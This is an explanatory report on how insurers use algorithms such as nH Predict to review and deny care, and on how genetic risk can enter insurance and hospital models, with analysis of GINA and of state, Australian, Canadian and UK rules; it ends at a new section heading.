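Insurers review some treatments in advance (prior authorization). During a nursing facility stay, they check at intervals whether the stay is still medically necessary (continued stay review) and can stop paying from a set date. They can also refuse to pay a bill after treatment ends. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives the same payment for a member whether or not it approves the care, so every refusal that isn't overturned saves it money.

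Some software checks doctors' requests against written coverage criteria. It can approve a knee scan at once if the patient's record shows the right symptoms and six weeks of failed physiotherapy. Insurers can also use software to refuse payment in bulk. Cigna is defending a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

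Other software determines which cases a person reviews and when. It may do this by predicting how long a patient will need care. One example is nH Predict, the UnitedHealth tool at issue in the most prominent lawsuit over coverage algorithms.

### When an average becomes a limit

Suppose 100 people go to a nursing facility after breaking a hip. Eighty need to stay 15 days. The other 20 need 30 days because they also have heart failure or dementia, or live alone up a flight of stairs. The average is 18 days, and a model that can't distinguish the two groups will predict 18 days for everyone.

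If the insurer stops paying on day 18, the first 80 patients have already gone home, but the other 20 lose 12 days of coverage each. The insurer avoids paying for 240 of 1,800 days, all of them for the patients who needed the most care.

A model with better information would predict 30 days for the slower group, but that is still an average. Let T be the number of days a patient needs and m(x) the average for patients with features x. If the insurer stops paying at the average, the expected loss is

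days lost = E[max(T − m(x), 0) | X = x]

If coverage ends at the predicted average recovery time for each type of patient, some patients lose days of care they need unless everyone of that type recovers in exactly the same time. If half the complex patients need 20 days and half need 40, coverage ends at day 30 and the group loses an average of five needed days per patient. If half the faster patients need 14 days and half need 16, that group loses an average of half a day. Complex patients lose more in this example because their recovery times vary more, even though the model predicts both averages correctly.

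Past stays are also a doubtful measure of need, because some patients left when their coverage ended. If the 20 slower patients all leave on day 18, the recorded average falls to 15.6 days. If the insurer then retrains the model on those records and applies the new limit, the average falls to about 15.1 days. After two rounds, the slower patients' recorded stays are almost as short as everyone else's, although they still need 30 days.

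### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another member's estate sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict.

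The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations that nH Predict compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care the patient needs after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow it. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, the company promptly issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that got near the end of the appeals process so that nobody could complete it.

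UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a planning aid that estimates a patient's length of stay, likely recovery and need for help at home. Care coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. Only physicians can deny it, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing a stay, but they stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

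Even if a physician makes every denial, the timing of reviews can put patients who need longer stays at greater risk of losing coverage too early. Suppose reviews start on the predicted discharge date, day 18, and recur every five days. At each review, there is a 10% chance that a physician wrongly ends coverage. A patient who needs 15 days goes home before the first review. A patient who needs 30 days has reviews on days 18, 23 and 28, and a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of losing coverage too early.

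Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days that the algorithm projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If managers applied the target to each coordinator's average, a coordinator with a typical mix of the hip patients above could meet it without cutting anyone's stay short. But if half of a coordinator's 20 patients were slow to recover, they would need 450 days in total against a projection of 360, and the coordinator would have to cut about 86 days to meet the target. Coordinators who served the sickest patients would therefore be under the most pressure to end stays.

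Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The court will therefore consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether the denials were medically reasonable, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not establish that the algorithm underestimated anyone's needs.

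The plaintiffs also calculate their losses without answering that question. One measure, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is the extra premium that members paid because they expected a different review process.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and how the company rewarded and disciplined coordinators. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth as a reviewer at the same time as the tool, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. The court did not require UnitedHealth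 to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which outside experts would need to test it for label bias.

The case is due to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. In a similar case in Kentucky, five Humana members accuse the company of using nH Predict "in place of real doctors" (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

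### What the "90% error rate" means

In their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the Lokken plaintiffs said UnitedHealth knew that its model had "a 90% error rate". News reports and social media posts have repeated the figure since. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the result of a test of the model's predictions. According to the same complaint, roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

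BenefitsPRO (2023) describes the 90% more narrowly, as the rate at which federal administrative law judges reverse denials. Patients normally reach such a judge only after losing two earlier appeals, so few would get that far without a strong case or a determined family.

The reversal rate therefore reveals little about all the other denials. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and every failed appeal confirms a right one, the error rate among all denials lies between

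a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

Based on the complaint's figures, the share of all denials that would be reversed if appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 90% reversal rate too high for denials in general. But many people with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to do the paperwork. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the patient, because the first request may have lacked a document.

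KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* has better figures, which cover Medicare Advantage as a whole. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. About 380,000 denials were therefore overturned, while 3.6 million were never appealed. By the formula above, between 9% and 98% of all the denials were wrong.

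New federal rules required insurers in several markets to publish their prior authorization rates for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these rates from the largest insurers. The last column covers standard requests only.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
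|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act Marketplaces | 18% | 16% | 43% |

The 2024 figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and the 2025 figures cover only six, so the two years aren't directly comparable. In 2025, UnitedHealth denied 17% of standard Medicare Advantage requests, the highest rate among the six insurers KFF examined, and Elevance denied 5%. A higher denial rate doesn't necessarily mean more denials per member. KFF found in earlier data that insurers with lower denial rates tended to review more requests, so the number of denials per member was similar.

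Denials of nursing facility care vary even more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) describes a federal inspector general's report on 19 Medicare Advantage organizations. The organizations denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%, and the three largest denied more than most of the others. All 19 must follow Medicare's coverage criteria, so differences in how strictly they review requests probably explain part of the gap.

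None of these figures shows whether patients at high social or genetic risk receive more denials than others. Insurers publish percentages for all members and services combined, without breaking them down by income, race, help at home or inherited conditions. They don't have to report which denials involved an algorithm either. A researcher with individual claims could compare denials by income, but would need to know what the algorithm recommended in each case to measure the algorithm's effect.

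### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has required prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds.

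KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year. Few people use the services that the model subjects to prior authorization, and skin substitutes account for the vast majority of the spending on them. The cost of skin substitutes has grown mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't directly change.

How CMS pays the companies may matter more if the pilot expands. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's criteria and the refusal stands, but CMS lists no payment for an approval. CMS calculates the payment by applying a discount, a payment rate, and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed to the average cost of the service in that region. If a doctor skips prior authorization, the company reviews the bill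 before Medicare pays it and can earn a share of any amount it denies.

A share of averted spending is itself an objective. If B is the average cost of the service, s is the company's share after all adjustments, and p is the chance that someone gets the refusal overturned, then

expected payment for a refusal = (1 − p) × s × B

Suppose a service costs $10,000 and the company's share is 10%, an invented figure. One patient attends a large clinic whose billing staff resubmit every refused request and usually win, so p is 0.9 and a refusal is worth $100 to the company. Another patient has the same wound but attends a small clinic that seldom resubmits, so p is 0.2 and a refusal is worth $800. If the company's engineers tuned the software to produce refusals that stand, it could learn to refuse patients whose clinics rarely object, even if nobody at the company intended this.

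According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS argues that the companies have no incentive to deny care wrongly and have a financial incentive to get decisions right the first time. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company bears the cost of each new review but can receive only one payment per patient for a given service, and it loses that payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot.

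The rules on resubmission and appeals give the company a reason to avoid a wrong refusal when someone is likely to challenge it. But if the small clinic gives up, its patient has to depend on the company's own review and CMS's audits.

Early results are sparse. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that companies in Texas initially approved about 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first check, which suggests that the first check stops many requests that meet the criteria and that human review corrects many of these decisions. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* reports that hospitals have told Congress their patients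 now wait longer for care. Hospitals lose revenue when Medicare refuses payment, so independent figures would be more convincing.

EFF, a digital rights group, writes that little is known about the AI systems the companies use. According to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain the contracts and payment terms. Those documents could show what share of the savings each company keeps, but researchers would also need records of individual decisions to find out whether poorer patients are refused more often.

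### The insurers' case

Insurers have good reasons to review care before they pay for it. An unnecessary knee operation costs money and exposes the patient to infection and blood clots for no benefit. UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that CMS accepts such reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Fierce Healthcare's *KFF* reports that traditional Medicare also denied 22.5% of prior authorization requests in 2024, although it required far fewer of them, and only for a small set of services.

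Software can also speed up approvals. In *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025), CMS says some Medicare Advantage plans reported almost instant approval for services with very clear criteria. KFF found that the median standard request took about a day to answer in 2025, when the legal limit in Medicare Advantage was 14 days, and it thinks technology probably explains part of that speed. Predicting how long a patient will stay can also be useful. If naviHealth's coordinators learn early that a woman who lives alone will need a walking frame and a home nurse, they can arrange both before she leaves.

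These benefits may not reach the patients with the greatest needs. Software can quickly approve a request that fits the criteria, such as a scan for an otherwise healthy person with a typical knee injury. Someone with kidney failure, dementia and a broken hip is less likely to fit a standard rule and more likely to wait for a person to review the case. Such patients could wait much longer than the median of one day, and insurers don't have to report how widely their response times vary. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years.

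## Can genetic risk be used against patients?

The patients in those coverage disputes were already ill, but an insurer or hospital can also use genetic risk against people before a disease appears. Federal law stops US health insurers from using genetic risk to decide whom to accept or what premiums to charge. Life, disability and long-term-care insurers can still use it in most states, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) does not restrict how hospitals rank patients for care. There appears to be no public record of a deployed health algorithm that gave people less care or worse coverage because of genetic risk.

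### How genetic risk enters a model

The most direct input is a single-gene test result. Prince and Schwarcz explain in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) that people with more than a certain number of repeats in one gene will almost always develop Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, and people below a threshold never will. A harmful BRCA1 variant predicts disease less reliably, since some carriers never get cancer.

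Most common diseases depend on thousands of variants, each with a small effect, and a polygenic score adds these effects up. Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance*, describe how researchers build one. They compare the DNA of many people with and without a disease to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with it. The score is then a weighted sum

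score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that a person carries (0, 1 or 2) and βⱼ is the variant's estimated effect.

A genetic risk score might use three variants with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. A man with one copy of the first and two of the second scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. His neighbor, with one copy of the second and two of the third, scores 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. For diseases, the weights are usually logarithms of odds ratios, so the man's odds of the disease are e^0.8, or about 2.2, times his neighbor's. If the neighbor's risk is 5%, the man's is about 10.5%, so he will probably never get the disease.

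Family history is older and cheaper than either kind of test. The child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a grandchild has a 25% chance if nobody knows whether their parent inherited it.

A model can also pick up genetic risk from ordinary insurance claims. A breast scan at 30, a visit to a genetic counselor, or a mother's cancer bills on the same family policy may indicate an inherited risk. A cost model trained on a family's claims may therefore include genetic risk even if its developer adds no genetic variables.

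Newer tools combine several of these sources. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* (Yanes, Tiller and colleagues, 2024) cites CanRisk, which estimates breast and ovarian cancer risk from single-gene results, a polygenic score, family history, and clinical and lifestyle factors. Google's Med-Gemini can process polygenic scores alongside health records and medical images. Ramanan and colleagues worry that such models will pick up correlations between genes and environment that have no biological basis. For example, if a variant is more common in a poor region, it can look like a cause of the diseases that poverty brings. The score would then partly measure social risk, but an insurer or doctor would interpret it as biological risk.

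### Rebuilding a genetic signal without DNA

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a seemingly neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the company at least partly because of that harm. Their main example is a life insurer whose AI charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for BRCA testing among African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely than other people to have BRCA variants in their family, though the insurer may not know that this is the reason.

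By the same definition, the insurer is probably not discriminating by race, even if most of the people it overcharges are Black. Membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included each applicant's race, but probably not at all in one that included BRCA status.

A model can pick up genetic risk from other inputs, even without genetic data. In a hypothetical example, a life insurer covers 10,000 women, 100 of whom carry a harmful BRCA variant. Over the life of the policy, a carrier costs $10,000 more in claims than other women. One of the model's inputs is whether a woman had a breast MRI before she was 35. Eighty of the carriers had one, compared with 99 of the other 9,900 women.

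| | Women | Carriers | Share who are carriers | Average extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scan | 179 | 80 | 45% | $4,470 |
| No early scan | 9,821 | 20 | 0.2% | $20 |

The model learns to add about $4,450 to the expected claims of any woman who had an early scan. With C for claims, X for the scan and G for carrier status, the scan is purely a proxy if

E[C | X = 1] > E[C | X = 0], but E[C | X = 1, G] = E[C | X = 0, G]

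The scan predicts claims overall, but not among carriers alone or among non-carriers alone. Under the model, the 99 women who had a scan for some other reason pay extra for a variant they don't have, while the 20 carriers who skipped the scan pay almost nothing extra. Carriers who look after their health therefore pay more than carriers who don't.

Removing genetic test results from a model's inputs may not help for long. Prince and Schwarcz expect a model without genetic results or family history to rely on weaker proxies, such as spending habits, location data or visits to a patient support website. They call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when a banned trait predicts the objective and no permitted data capture the same information more directly.

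That argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how much the genetic signal adds to other data. A model can't learn much about a rare variant unless its training data include enough carriers. Polygenic risk is widespread but weaker. Yanes and colleagues cite early research in which risk factors that doctors already measure in middle age accounted for a substantial part of polygenic risk. An insurer that knows an applicant's blood pressure and cholesterol may therefore gain little by reconstructing a genetic score for heart disease.

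How useful genetic information is also depends on the objective. A life insurer predicts deaths over decades, so a healthy carrier's risk of cancer affects its forecast. A hospital that predicts next year's spending has much less use for that information, because a healthy carrier will probably cost little next year apart from her scans.

### Lower accuracy outside European ancestries

More than 80% of the data behind polygenic scores come from people of European ancestry, according to Yanes and colleagues. The scores work less well for everyone else. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* reports that predictions from a large study of height explained only 10–20% of the variation in height among people of other ancestries. The height study, by Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), reported about 40% for people of European ancestry. Height is one of the easiest traits to predict from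 DNA, so these percentages don't carry over to diseases, but researchers have repeatedly found the same gap between ancestries in similar work.

Part of the reason is that variant frequencies and the correlations between variants differ around the world. A variant that marks a nearby harmful gene in one population may not mark it in another. A variant's effect can also depend on a person's surroundings. *The Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic Polygenic Scores* (Callier and Prince, 2024) cites research in which scores lost accuracy even among people of similar ancestry who differed in age, sex or socioeconomic status.

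A hospital that used such a score to offer early screening would miss more high-risk people in groups that the data underrepresent, and it would alarm more people who are not at risk. Similar errors have already occurred in single-gene testing. Callier and Prince describe patients of African or unspecified ancestry whose laboratory reports wrongly indicated a genetic cause of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease. Later simulations suggested that including even a few Black Americans in the comparison groups could have prevented these errors. The companies Myriad and Ambry at first marketed polygenic tests only to people of European ancestry, which avoided some errors but left everyone else without the tests.

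The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, adds that some polygenic scores predict a trait less well than conventional diagnostic methods, whatever the person's ancestry. A person's score can also change when researchers add data or improve their methods. An insurer that used a score to price a 30-year policy might therefore be relying on a number that its laboratory would revise within a year.

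### Has a deployed algorithm done this?

The insurance examples in Prince and Schwarcz's article are hypothetical, and no real case involving a health insurer or hospital seems to have become public, partly because polygenic scores are still uncommon in medicine. *Precision Medicine—Are We There Yet?* found few examples in routine practice in 2024. The most active area was cancer screening, where patients with high scores get more tests. *Molecular mastery*, published in December 2025, describes the scores as still being validated for routine clinical use.

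Most documented cases of genetic discrimination involve insurers' use of single-gene results. Yanes and colleagues cite reports of companies that refused cover or raised premiums, sometimes for people who had already taken steps to lower their risk. Nobody knows how common this is, because most research relies on applicants' reports and the industry's data are hard to obtain. For the same reason, an algorithm could be doing something similar without outsiders noticing.

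The UK liver score comes close to a documented example of genetic risk being used against patients, since some of the younger patients it ranked low had inherited diseases. But those patients were already ill, and they ranked low because the score didn't count survival beyond five years, not because it penalized inherited risk.

A hospital could penalize genetic risk without meaning to. Suppose a transplant program ranks candidates by expected years of life and adds a polygenic score for heart disease to its survival model. Candidates with high scores would have shorter predicted survival and move down the list, even if their hearts were healthy. The prediction would be least reliable for candidates of non-European ancestry.

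### What GINA forbids

GINA prohibits health insurers from using genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums, and employers from using it when hiring, firing or promoting. It does not cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 employees.

According to Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026) in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, genetic information includes a person's own genetic tests, family members' genetic tests, and diseases that have appeared in family members. It also includes requesting genetic services or taking part in research that includes them, but not a person's age or sex. The employment regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, extends the definition of family to great-great-grandparents and first cousins once removed.

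GINA also limits how insurers collect this information. A health plan generally can't reward members for filling in a questionnaire that asks about family medical history, according to a Department of Labor compliance guide. An insurer can still ask for a genetic test when the result affects whether it should pay for a treatment.

The protection ends when the disease "manifests", meaning that a suitably trained health professional has diagnosed it or could reasonably do so without relying mainly on genetic information. A healthy woman with a BRCA1 variant is therefore protected. If she develops breast cancer, GINA treats the cancer as genetic information about her sister but not about her. The woman can then rely on the Affordable Care Act, which bans higher premiums for existing illness.

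The boundary between genetic risk and manifested disease is harder to draw for diseases that develop slowly. Park and colleagues imagine a factory worker with mild breathlessness and a high polygenic score for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. A court might decide that the disease has already manifested. GINA could still protect him if his employer fired him because of the future risk his score showed, but he would have to prove that this was the reason.

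Whether GINA covers a risk a model infers depends on the model's inputs. A mother's cancer claim is information about disease in a family member, so an insurer can't use it to raise her daughter's premium. A bill for genetic counseling should count as evidence of a genetic service. Early breast scans and shopping habits fit neither category.

Many scores mix genetic and other data. Park and colleagues argue that GINA covers these scores because genetic information is still genetic information when it is combined with age or smoking. They concede that the statute doesn't address the point explicitly and suggest that Congress clarify it. They leave open what should happen to scores with no genetic inputs, the kind that worries Prince and Schwarcz.

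In health insurance, the Affordable Care Act partly closes this gap by allowing insurers to use only four factors to set premiums: age, tobacco use, location, and whether the plan covers an individual or a family. Even if a model inferred a BRCA variant perfectly, the insurer couldn't charge a higher premium for it. However, the rule does not stop an insurer from designing or advertising a plan to deter carriers, and some products, such as short-term plans, are exempt.

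GINA does little to limit how hospitals allocate care. Park and colleagues note that it lets clinicians request genetic tests and use polygenic scores to guide treatment and screening. Patients need clinicians to have this freedom, since a BRCA1 result is useful only if a doctor can act on it. But GINA does not distinguish between using that result to raise a carrier's priority for scans and using it to lower her priority for a transplant.

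Disability law may not cover genetic risk either. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a genetic predisposition alone is a disability under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A federal appeals court has said that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not one. Section 1557, the nondiscrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act, protects patients with disabilities but does not mention genetic risk.

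### Gaps in state law

States may go further than GINA, and Florida has gone furthest. Since 2020, it has barred life, long-term-care and disability insurers from requesting or using genetic test results to decide on coverage or premiums (Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases, *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance*, 2026). Most other states that regulate these insurers let them use genetic information under certain conditions.

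Prince (2025) criticized these conditions in a letter to the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which was drafting a model law for states to copy. At least nine states require an actuarial justification, so an insurer can use a result if statistics support it. The usual complaint is that accurate predictions are used against people, so this rule permits most of what applicants fear. Other laws require the applicant's consent, but an insurer can refuse to process an application without it.

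The draft's central clause had similar weaknesses. It barred a life insurer from canceling a policy "solely" because of genetic information, so an insurer that weighed a BRCA result together with the applicant's age could argue that it had not relied solely on the result. Prince wrote that the clause merely codified what insurers already do.

Another gap comes from how laws define genetic information. Many state laws, like the draft, count a variant only if it is linked to a disease. Callier and Prince give the example of a polygenic score for risk tolerance, which researchers have associated with speeding. A life insurer might want to use that score, and some state laws might not cover it because it does not predict a disease. These definitions also exclude variants that protect against disease, so an insurer could offer discounts to people who have them and leave everyone else paying more.

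In *Genetic information in insurance*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Prince and Theresa Eckel argue that states need clearer and stronger laws for life, long-term-care and disability insurers. According to the University of Iowa College of Law (2026), where Prince teaches, they also propose questions for legislators to answer when writing those laws. Current laws vary by state, so two sisters with the same variant can have different rights if they live in different states.

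### Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom

Other countries have concentrated on life insurance, which GINA leaves out.

| Rule | Applies to life insurers? | What it forbids | When an insurer may use a test result | Are relatives' diagnoses protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINA, United States | No | Health insurers' use of genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums | To decide whether to pay for a treatment | Yes |
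| Australian Act, 2026 | Yes | Seeking or using genetic test information in underwriting | If the applicant volunteers it and is no worse off | No |
| Canadian Act, 2017 | Yes | Requiring a test, or the results of one, as a condition of a contract | With the person's written consent | No |
| UK code | Yes | Requiring a test, or asking for most predictive results | For Huntington's disease above a set amount of cover, or if a volunteered result helps the applicant | No |

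Australia's ban took effect on October 8, 2026. It replaced a 2019 industry agreement that let insurers ask for genetic test results when an applicant wanted more than 500,000 Australian dollars of death cover. According to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), an insurer now commits an offense if it solicits or uses protected genetic information when deciding whether to offer life insurance and on what terms. The offense is strict liability, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the insurer meant to break the law. The maximum fine is 60 penalty units, the standard measure for Australian fines, while the civil penalty for the same conduct can reach 5,000 units.

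Protected information includes the results of any genetic test that the applicant or a genetic relative has had. It also includes whether either of them has taken, plans to take, or has been advised to take a test. The term "soliciting" is also broad, so an insurer that asks for an applicant's full medical records may break the law if those records could contain test results.

An insurer may use a result only if the applicant, or the applicant's doctor or agent, knowingly provided it without being asked. The applicant must also consent in writing, and using the result must not disadvantage anyone covered by the policy. This exception helps someone who has tested negative for Huntington's disease but whose father had it. The Australian Treasury (2026) consulted in June on draft regulations about how the ban applies to certain genetic predispositions.

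Insurers can still use family history because the Act's definition leaves out any disease that a doctor has clinically diagnosed in the applicant or a relative, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test. An article in BioNews (2026) by a co-leader of DNA Screen, an Australian genetic screening study, explains that the law protects the decision to take a test, while life insurance remains based on individual risk. That purpose seems to explain why family history is left out, since people can't choose their relatives' illnesses and being asked about them doesn't discourage anyone from testing.

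The exception for favorable test results could increase the effect of family history on premiums. Suppose 100 applicants each have a parent with Huntington's disease, and 50 of them have inherited it. If 20 of those who haven't inherited it volunteer their negative results, 50 of the remaining 80 will develop the disease, so the average risk rises from 50% among the original 100 to 62.5% among the 80. An insurer that priced this group by its claims could charge all 80 more without seeing any positive results.

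Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act applies to anyone who provides goods or services, not only insurers, and it has no financial limit. *How Old Are You, Actuarily?* (Rud and Uberoi, 2025) criticizes the Act's reliance on consent, because applicants who don't know they can refuse may feel obliged to share their results. Only the person who took the test has to consent, so an insurer might use a mother's results to judge her children.

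Rud and Uberoi also doubt that the Act can keep up with new tests. Insurers are interested in epigenetic clocks, which estimate how fast a body is aging from chemical marks on its DNA. These marks are partly heritable, but they also vary with stress, poor housing and access to care, so charging higher premiums based on them could penalize genetic and social risk at once. Rud and Uberoi think Canadian courts would probably apply the Act to epigenetic clocks. The Act would not cover similar clocks that measure proteins, because it defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA or chromosomes.

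The UK relies on an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Yanes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that member insurers may ask for a predictive result only for Huntington's disease, and only when the applicant wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. The limits are £300,000 for critical illness cover and £30,000 for income protection.

None of the four rules clearly covers a genetic risk that a model infers from shopping or location data, because they all define protected information by its source, such as a test or a relative's illness.

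### The argument from adverse selection

Insurers argue that they need to know what the applicant knows. If a woman learns that she is likely to die young and the insurer doesn't, she can buy a large policy at the ordinary price. When many people do this, claims rise and the insurer has to raise premiums. Some healthy customers then leave, which pushes premiums up again. Conley (2019) warns that this adverse selection can end in a "death spiral" in which only people at high risk still want the insurance.

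A simple formula shows what the size of the effect depends on. Let q be the share of buyers who know they are at high risk, k the ratio of their claims to other people's for each dollar of cover, and m the ratio of the cover they buy to what others buy. If the insurer has to charge everyone the same rate, that rate is

(1 − q + qmk) / (1 − q + qm)

times what the other buyers would pay on their own. Suppose 0.5% of buyers know they are at high risk and their claims are three times as high. If they buy ordinary amounts of cover, the rate rises by 1%. If they buy ten times as much as other people, it rises by 9.6%. If that increase then drives away half of the other customers, the share of high-risk buyers doubles to about 1%, and the total increase reaches 18%.

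Published forecasts vary for much the same reason. Prince reports that actuarial models of a ban predict premium increases ranging from a fraction of 1% to 12%. The 12% forecast assumed that three-quarters of people with a positive result would buy policies ten times the average size. Prince, who favors a ban, argues that neither the evidence on buyers' behavior nor insurers' own practices support a figure that high. When Canada was considering its Act, its privacy commissioner asked two statistical experts to model the effect, and both predicted it would be negligible in the medium term.

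Experience so far supports the lower estimates. Prince found no evidence that premiums rose in Florida after 2020, or that restrictions destabilized the market in Canada or the UK, which has limited insurers' use of genetic results for more than 25 years. The industry replies that five years is too short to judge Florida. The British record is also limited as evidence for a total ban, because the code's exception for large policies covers some of the cases insurers fear most. Canada's Act has no such exception, so its experience since 2017 is more informative.

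Long-term-care insurance may be more vulnerable. Dementia often leads to years of expensive care, and a common gene variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Conley cites a 2009 study in which people who learned they had a higher genetic risk of Alzheimer's said they would be more likely to buy this kind of insurance. He concludes that banning insurers from using genetic information would not be enough, because customers can calculate their own scores. He would require everyone to have long-term-care insurance, ban price differences and subsidize people who can't afford the premiums. This would end adverse selection, since nobody could opt out, but it would need far more political support than a ban on using test results.

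The forecasts made for Canada's privacy commissioner did not cover polygenic scores. Yanes and colleagues expect these scores to cause little adverse selection because almost everyone has a high score for some diseases and a low score for others. However, they also describe a study of older people that combined scores for 27 common conditions. The tenth of participants with the highest combined scores had a median lifespan 2.6 years shorter, and the researchers proposed using the measure in life insurance. Differences in risk therefore remain after the scores are combined. Yanes and colleagues think it would be worthwhile to study how the scores would affect the cost of insurance.

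Some countries limit the danger by letting insurers use genetic results only for very large policies. Prince prefers a full ban but recommends this approach as a compromise. In the formula, a limit on cover keeps m low, and m is what makes the pessimistic forecasts so high.

### Fear of insurers and the decision to test

Supporters of bans also argue that the fear of losing insurance stops people from taking tests that could save their lives. In DNA Screen, researchers tested about 10,000 young Australian adults for variants in ten genes that carry a high risk of cancer or heart disease. About one in 50 had a variant linked to a disease that doctors could prevent or treat early. Among people who signed up but then dropped out, more than half of those who answered a survey gave insurance concerns as a reason. Prince cites a large multi-site genomics study in which 13% of people who declined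 to take part mentioned discrimination.

The two figures differ widely, and neither measures the share of the population that avoids testing. The Australian survey covered people who had wanted a test enough to sign up, at a time when life insurers could still ask about the results in some cases. People may also name insurance when they have several reasons for dropping out. Still, if the dropouts resembled the participants, about one in 50 of them missed an early warning of a preventable disease.

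Patients can be harmed even if insurers never use the results, because people who expect to be penalized may avoid the test. An algorithm that charged women for early breast scans would add to the problem, because refusing a genetic test would no longer be enough to protect them and they would have a reason to avoid the scan too. Australia's ban should produce better evidence on how much this fear deters people. If fear of life insurers was a major obstacle, more of the people who sign up for screening should now go through with it.

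## Which laws reach an objective that names no protected group?

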